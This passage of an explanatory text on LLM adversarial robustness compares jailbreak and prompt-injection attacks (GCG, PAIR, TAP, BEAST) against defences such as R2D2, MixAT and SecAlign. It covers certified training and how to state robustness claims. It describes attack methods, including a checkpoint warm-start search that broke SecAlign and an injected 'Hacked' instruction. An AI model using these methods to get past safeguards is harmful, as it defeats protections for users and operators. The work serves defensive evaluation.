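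Two of the four exceptions involve R2D2. TAP prompts made on the undefended Zephyr succeeded against R2D2 on 25% of the 40 requests, while TAP aimed directly at R2D2 succeeded on 15%. The direct attack therefore missed a successful rewording for at least four requests. PAIR prompts made on the CAT model succeeded against R2D2 on 20% of requests, compared with 7.5% for PAIR aimed directly at R2D2. In each of the other two exceptions, prompts made on another model succeeded once against MixAT on Zephyr-7B, where the direct attack never succeeded.

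R2D2's row also includes the case that tests on classifiers have left open, in which GCG strings made on another model are sent to a model trained on GCG. None of the strings from the three surrogates worked, but the strings may have been weak. The undefended Zephyr complied with 85% of requests without a suffix, but only 50% when GCG strings made on the CAT and MixAT models were added. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 25% of requests, with or without GCG strings made on the undefended Zephyr. R2D2 also refuses most requests that look suspicious, so these results can't show whether it resists transferred strings in particular.

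Testing only with transferred strings would have seriously overstated how well MixAT protects Llama-3-8B. GCG strings from all three surrogates failed every time, but GCG run on the MixAT-trained model itself succeeded on 22.5% of requests.

### Why one model may not resist every kind of change

Training on several attacks requires a rule for combining them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two. If A₁ to Aₙ are the attacks, the "average" and "max" losses for an input are

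$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,A_i(x,\theta),y)\qquad\qquad L_{\max}=\max_i L(\theta,A_i(x,\theta),y).$$

Training on several attacks can minimize either the average or the maximum of their losses on each input. If one attack causes a loss of 0.2 and another a loss of 1.4, averaging gives a loss of 0.8 and trains on both examples, while taking the maximum gives 1.4 and trains only on the second. The maximum matches the per-input worst case more closely. Both methods run every attack on every input, so the compute needed grows with the number of attacks.

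Tramèr and Boneh then proved that in some settings no model can resist two kinds of change at once, however it is trained. In their example, a classifier must distinguish two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its inputs include one strong feature, x₀, which equals the label with probability p₀ of at least one half and the opposite label otherwise. The other inputs are d weak features, each with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

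Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. Each feature alone is almost useless, but for class +1 their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. One attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04, which can move the mean of the sum from 200 to −200 but hardly affects x₀. Another attacker may change the features by a total of 2, which can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists only the first attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists only the second.

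Combining the features cleverly doesn't help. Let the first attacker take an example of class +1 and lower each weak feature by 2η. The strong feature still equals +1 with probability p₀, while the weak features now have mean −η. Let the second attacker take an example of class −1 and reverse x₀. The strong feature again equals +1 with probability p₀, and the weak features have mean −η. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell which class they came from. Every time it answers +1 it is wrong about one class, and every time it answers −1 it is wrong about the other. The same holds with the classes exchanged. If R₁ and R₂ are the error rates against the two attackers, then

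$$R_1+R_2\ge 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tfrac12(R_1+R_2)\ge\tfrac12.$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer does as well as this bound allows.

The argument assumes that the two changes are just large enough to make the classes look alike and that no feature survives both. Real data may contain such features. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

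The theorem also concerns different kinds of change rather than different searches. If GCG and a beam search may both add any ten tokens to the end of an email, they have the same perturbation set, so the theorem gives no reason why a model could not resist both. It could apply to suffixes and rephrased requests, which follow different rules, but nobody has shown that those two conflict in this way. MixAT's low rates against both suggest that any conflict is mild, though they come with more refusals.

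Tramèr and Boneh found a smaller trade-off on real images from CIFAR-10, using the same two kinds of change: small changes to every pixel and larger ones with a limited total. A model trained only on the first kind was 71.0% accurate against it, but 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose the worse of the two for each image. Training with the max rule raised the second figure to 61.1%, and training with the average rule raised it to 59.4%. Without a trade-off, one model could have reached 66.2%. The follow-up *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that neither rule necessarily minimises the worst case and that the results vary between datasets.

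Training on several attacks can give less protection than it appears to. On handwritten digits, a model trained on three kinds of gradient attack seemed robust to all of them, but attacks that used no gradients reduced its accuracy to about half. The training had masked the gradients for two of the three kinds, so adding more gradient attacks had not exposed the problem.

An attacker can also combine changes. A CIFAR-10 model trained on small pixel changes and on rotations was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. MixAT, unlike DualAT, trains on its two kinds of change combined, and it had the lower worst-case attack success rate on both models where the paper compares them. But the attacks in the MixAT tests ran separately, so none was a GCG search on a request that PAP had already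 rewritten, which is the obvious next step for an attacker.

### Proving robustness to every permitted swap

However many attacks the training loop includes, they bound the worst case only from below. A proof bounds it from above. If U is a number that the loss provably can't exceed for any input in the perturbation set S(x), then

$$L(\theta,A(x,\theta),y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\ \le\ U(\theta,x,y).$$

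Certified training lowers the right-hand side instead of the left, which forces the maximum down with it.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this for text classifiers. Their attacker may replace any or all of the words in a text, each with one of up to eight words of similar meaning. A typical IMDB film review then has about 10³¹ permitted versions, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

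Their method, interval bound propagation, never lists these versions. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each number inside the model could take, one layer at a time. Suppose the attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "great", and the model represents the three words as (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3). Whichever word the attacker picks, the first number lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. If the next layer computes twice the first number minus the second, its result must lie between

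$$2(0.6)-0.5=0.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(0.9)-0.2=1.6.$$

The lower bound uses the lowest value of the number with a positive weight and the highest value of the one with a negative weight, and the upper bound does the opposite. The three words give 1.4, 0.7 and 1.5, so the upper bound is slightly too high, because it is calculated for a word at (0.9, 0.2) and no such word exists.

The method saves work when the model combines words. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one such result for each of three words and calls the review positive if the total is above 0. If the intervals are 0.7 to 1.6, −0.3 to 0.4 and −0.1 to 0.2, the total can't fall below 0.3. This bound covers every combination of swaps, including pairs that are harmful only together and that a greedy search might miss. If the second interval started at −0.9 instead, the lowest possible total would be −0.3, and the method couldn't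 certify the review. There might still be no successful attack, because the bound may be too loose.

During training, Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound U. They started with narrow intervals and gradually widened them until they covered all the permitted words. The table compares three versions of a small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic search, which keeps a population of altered reviews and combines the most successful ones.

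| Training | Accuracy under the genetic search | Accuracy proven for every permitted swap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random permitted swaps added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the certified model, the two figures differ by only 0.8 percentage points. A beam search, a much longer genetic search or a review altered on a surrogate model could not push accuracy on these 1,000 reviews below 74.2% if it used only permitted swaps. For the model trained on random swaps, worst-case accuracy could lie between 0.3% and 35.2%.

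Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. Checking the guarantee by calculating bounds for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic search took more than three hours. Jia and colleagues did not try adversarial training with a search at every step because they considered it too slow, so the comparison doesn't show that certified training works better than adversarial training.

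The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the permitted set, such as those where an attacker adds or deletes a word, makes a typing error, or uses a similar word that isn't one of the eight allowed. Making the set larger is difficult. Jia and colleagues considered making the model treat all similar words as identical, which would give a guarantee without computing bounds. But chains of similar words would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

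### How far proofs reach for large models

Interval bounds tend to loosen as a model gets deeper, because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on one another. If a number x lies between 0.7 and 1.6, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent and gives a range from −0.9 to 0.9. This kind of error recurs at every layer of a deep network. In the IMDB tests, certified training had its lowest proven accuracy, 63.0%, on an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence and so has long chains of computation. All the networks tested were far smaller than today's language models.

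Protection is still hard to prove for large models. The bound that He and colleagues proved applies to classifiers built on models with billions of parameters, but it depends on an assumption. Their training checks this assumption for only some disturbances, so the bound does not yet guarantee protection against every search.

A proof is also harder to get for a chat model than for a film review classifier, which has only one margin to bound. Harmful replies can take countless forms, and recognizing them requires a judge. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that generate text. A spam filter built on a language model avoids this problem because it has only two answers. But if the attacker may append any ten tokens, the intervals for each added position must enclose the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, and bounds that start so wide are unlikely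 to certify many messages.

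## How should a claim of robustness be tested and worded?

Without a proof, a developer who calls a model robust is relying on attacks that failed, and such evidence has often been misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

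### How a better starting point turned 0% into 80%

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) tested SecAlign, a defence against instructions that an attacker plants in text the model is only supposed to process. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses so that it prefers answering the user to obeying the planted instruction. It is not adversarial training against GCG or BEAST, but its designers had tested it with GCG and reported attack success rates of 0% and 1% on two models.

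In one test prompt, the user asks for outdoor activities that suit the weather. The attacker alters the weather data by adding an order to print the word "Hacked", followed by an optimised suffix. The attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word, so nobody has to judge whether the reply is harmful.

When Yang and colleagues ran BEAST directly on a Llama-3-8B model trained with SecAlign, it failed on all 20 samples. They then used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to give the search a better start:

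1. Attack the model as it was before the defence, which is easy.
2. Use the resulting suffix as the starting point for an attack on a slightly later checkpoint.
3. Repeat this until the search reaches the final model.

This warm-started search succeeded on 16 of 20 samples (80%). BEAST normally builds a suffix from left to right and can't start from an existing one, so the researchers changed it to keep the suffix at a fixed length and replace tokens at random positions. They don't say whether the direct run used the same modification or as much computation, and a difference in either could explain part of the gap. But all 16 suffixes worked on the final model, so it had these weaknesses even though the direct search found none. Gradient masking can't explain the direct search's failure, because BEAST uses no gradients.

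The corresponding test with GCG did control for computation. On 50 samples, GCG succeeded 6% of the time in its usual 500 steps and 12% when it had as many steps as the checkpoint attack. The checkpoint attack succeeded 88% of the time, so most of its advantage came from where each search began.

A sample of 20 is small, so even the direct search's own success rate is uncertain. Yang and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion. When an attack fails on all n inputs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

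$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}.$$

If an attack succeeds on none of 20 inputs, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still extends to 16%. With no successes on 50 inputs the upper limit is 7%, and getting it below 1% takes 381 inputs. A success rate of 80% on 20 inputs has an interval of about 58% to 92%. This is far above the interval for no successes, so 20 inputs are enough to show that the two searches differ, but not to measure either rate precisely. The GCG checkpoint attack, for instance, succeeded on all of one set of 20 inputs but on 88% of the set of 50.

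The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. It suggests that the same direct search would succeed on at most about 16% of similar inputs, but it gives no limit for a different search. Testing BEAST directly on thousands more samples would have narrowed the interval around a low success rate without revealing the weaknesses.

An ordinary attacker doesn't have a developer's training checkpoints, so the 80% success rate doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. It does show that the model has errors that an attacker might reach by another route. Yang and colleagues found two such routes for models whose parameters are public. In one, they blended the parameters of the original and defended models in varying proportions to make 51 stand-ins for the missing checkpoints, and GCG then succeeded on 90% of 20 samples.

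The other method used a surrogate model. They ran the checkpoint attack on their own SecAlign-trained Llama-3-8B to find one suffix that worked on many prompts, then tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a published model with a related base and defence. The suffix succeeded 63.9% of the time without any further search on that model. A suffix made on the same surrogate with ordinary GCG never succeeded, so a developer who tested only that suffix would have measured another misleading 0% success rate. Suffixes made with the checkpoint attack on Mistral and Qwen surrogates also failed every time.

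### Noise that hides which defence works

Even with a suitable attack, the measurement may be too noisy to compare defences. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make fair comparison impossible. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use fewer requests. On Zephyr-7B, for example, the worst-case success rates of 15% against MixAT and 7.5% against MixAT with GCG represent six and three requests out of 40. Their Wilson intervals are about 7% to 29% and 3% to 20%, so the difference is weak evidence that adding GCG helped.

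Small choices in the test software also change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable settings for the prompt format, the filter on allowed tokens and the numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A ten-point difference in success rate between two defences could therefore come from the software.

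Mistakes in the attack code usually make a defence look better. Yang and colleagues found that the original SecAlign code optimised the suffix with one prompt format and tested it with another. When they repeated the tests, GCG's success rate was 6% instead of 0% on Llama-3-8B and 18% instead of 1% on Mistral-7B. They think the mismatch probably caused the low original figures.

Errors in judging can make a defence look worse. Suppose that a judge wrongly labels one harmless reply in 100 as harmful, and an attack may try 60 prompts for each request. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

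$$1-0.99^{60}\approx 45\%,$$

even if no prompt ever works. An attack that tests one finished prompt would show a false success rate of only 1%. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that they differed by up to 25% on particular attacks and up to 24% on particular models. They recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

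A defence can also gain an unfair advantage if its training uses the same target replies as the test, as R2D2's training against GCG did. R2D2 resists other attacks that aim for these replies better than it resists PAIR, which relies less on them, and Beyer and colleagues suggest that the shared replies are the reason. A tester can check for this advantage by giving GCG a target phrase that the training never used.

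They acknowledge that small tests have advantages. Attacks on language models need hundreds of thousands of runs per request, and 50 requests can be enough when the effect is large, as in the checkpoint audit. Small tests are much less useful for ranking two defences whose success rates differ by a few points.

### Combining the results of three attacks

Suppose a developer tests a hardened spam filter on 100 messages that it classified correctly before the attack. GCG breaks 10, beam search breaks 15, and strings made on a surrogate break 12. The average is

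$$\frac{10+15+12}{3}\approx 12.3.$$

But a spammer can try all three attacks on each message and needs only one to work. The per-input worst case, introduced with the tests of mixed training, counts the messages that at least one attack breaks. This count depends on how much the attacks overlap in the messages they break.

| Overlap between the attacks | Messages broken by at least one |
|---|---|
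| Beam search breaks every message that the other two break | 15 |
| Partial overlap | Between 15 and 37 |
| No message is broken by more than one attack | 37 |

Suppose that GCG and beam search share 4 messages, GCG and the surrogate strings share 3, and beam search and the surrogate strings share 5, with 2 messages broken by all three. Adding the totals counts shared messages more than once, so we subtract the pairs and add back the messages common to all three:

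$$10+15+12-4-3-5+2=27.$$

The average of 12.3 is less than half of this, and the worst case can't be below 15, because beam search alone breaks that many messages. Averaging also makes the filter look more robust when weak attacks are added. If the developer adds a fourth attack that breaks only one message, the average falls to 9.5 even though the filter hasn't changed, while the worst case stays the same or rises by one.

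A reader who has only the three success rates can't tell whether the worst case is 15 or 37, so the developer should publish which attack broke which message. Readers could then also run Carlini and colleagues' check that white-box attacks do at least as well as transferred ones on each input, not just on average.

### What a claim should contain

A claim that others can test has to describe both the rules for the attacker and the attacks that the developer ran.

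| Part of the claim | What to state |
|---|---|
| Permitted edits | Whether the attacker may add, delete or replace tokens, and from what list |
| Positions | Where in the text the edits may go |
| Length | The maximum number of tokens changed or added, counted with the target's tokenizer |
| Search | The method, the number of candidates kept and the starting text |
| Steps | The number of steps and texts scored, and whether more steps broke more inputs |
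| Access | Parameters, probabilities or answers only |
| Surrogates | Which models, how they were trained and how often the examples fooled them |
| Re-running | Whether the attacks searched again on the hardened model or reused old examples |

It also helps to say what the claim leaves out. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, list the attacker's goals and access for their tests of chat models, then exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model or write the beginning of its reply. Readers can then see that the results don't apply to someone who downloads and retrains the model.

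Naming the search is important because a defence can make one attack harder and another easier. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. Within ten steps, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time against the original model and 75% against the version with extra training, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Testing with only one of these attacks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

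One step of GCG takes far more computation than one step of PAIR, so counting steps isn't enough to compare attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations each attack uses. They argue that making attacks require more computation can protect a system as effectively as making them fail, since an attacker may give up when the effort exceeds the reward. A claim about how much computation an attacker needs has to be based on the attack that needs the least. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per prompt on average to reach a 50% success rate, while prompts built from ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. A developer who measured only GCG would overstate the computation needed by a factor of more than 17.

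Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks on whether an attack tested the defence properly. Doubling the attack's steps should not raise its success rate, and it should succeed on a similar model without the defence. A surrogate model used to make examples should be as close to the target as possible. At least one attack should differ from the one used in training, and several near-copies of the same attack don't add much. They also warn that a defence can pass every check on their list and still be ineffective.

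Re-running an attack after further training shows how many new suffixes the search can find, which replaying old suffixes does not. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the SecAlign model on 30 samples with successful suffixes from the checkpoint attack, then re-ran that attack on 20 other samples, all of which it had broken before. It now succeeded on 10. When they trained on suffixes from ordinary GCG instead, it still succeeded on 17. Training and testing both used the same planted instruction, so the improvement may not extend to other instructions.

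### Rewriting a vague claim

Consider this claim: "Our adversarially trained spam filter is robust to token-substitution attacks, including unseen ones." Nobody can test it, because it doesn't say what the attacker may change or how many successes would refute it. A more precise version, with invented figures, might read:

> We trained the filter against GCG, with up to ten tokens added at the end of each message. We then tested it on 500 new spam messages that it had blocked before the attack. The attacker could inspect the filter fully and add up to ten tokens at the end, counted with the filter's tokenizer. Of the 500 messages, 31 got through under at least one of three attacks (6.2%; 95% interval 4.4% to 8.7%). The attacks were GCG with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, beam search with 15 candidates kept and 225 texts scored per round, and GCG strings made on two surrogate models,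 one ordinary and one hardened in the same way. We ran new GCG and beam searches on the hardened filter. Doubling GCG's steps got no more messages through. The filter blocked 1.1% of legitimate mail, compared with 0.9% before the training. We did not test tokens in other positions, longer additions or replaced words.

This version reports the results of three attacks and doesn't claim that every other attack will fail. Another researcher can repeat the test, add a fourth attack under the same rules and compare the results. If the new attack gets 30% of the same messages through, the filter is much weaker under its own threat model than the first three results suggested. An attack that succeeds with 20 tokens at the start wouldn't refute the claim, because the claim lists such changes as untested.

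A claim of robustness should include how the filter performs on legitimate mail, because a filter that blocks everything would withstand every attack. For a chat model, the equivalent is the share of harmless requests it refuses, which Beyer and colleagues say developers should always report alongside attack success.

### Is a narrow threat model worth defending?

The rewritten claim is still limited, because spammers can add more than ten tokens or put them somewhere other than the end. Training against suffixes did not reliably protect Howe and colleagues' classifiers when the attacker moved the tokens to the start. A developer could also choose rules for the attack that suit the defence, then report an accurate but useless success rate.

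Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why chat models make this objection harder to answer. An attack on an image classifier must limit its changes to the image because the correct answer depends on what the image shows. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "dog". But a chat model should withhold certain information whatever the prompt, so any prompt that obtains it counts as a successful attack, and this reasoning doesn't justify a limit of ten tokens. They also discuss the view that researchers were right to move from artificial problems to attackers without limits, because real systems face such attackers.

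Rando and colleagues nevertheless favour narrow problems for research into which defences work. An attack of any kind can show that a product is unsafe, but measuring progress requires fixed rules and a clear definition of success. They argue that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving the general one. Schwinn and colleagues also want measurable sub-problems, as a complement to broader assessment.

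A narrow test gives stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Carlini and colleagues make this point about limits on pixel changes. A model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who has more freedom, but a model that passes may still fail against that attacker. If a spam filter can't withstand ten tokens added to the end of a message, there is no need to test it against a spammer who can rewrite the whole message.

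Sometimes the narrow threat model is close to the real one. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants instructions usually controls only part of what the model reads, such as a document or web page. Suppose an application cuts each customer comment to 50 tokens and always inserts it at the same point in the prompt. Because the software enforces these limits on length and position, a test within them covers everything a customer can type there. The attacker can still choose any wording, so the test has to include fluent text as well as gibberish.

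A narrow claim is therefore easiest to justify when the system enforces the limits that the claim assumes. An ordinary mail filter doesn't, since the sender writes the whole message. Its developer can still use the ten-token test to compare training methods, but needs to test other positions, longer additions and reworded messages before relying on the filter to stop spammers.
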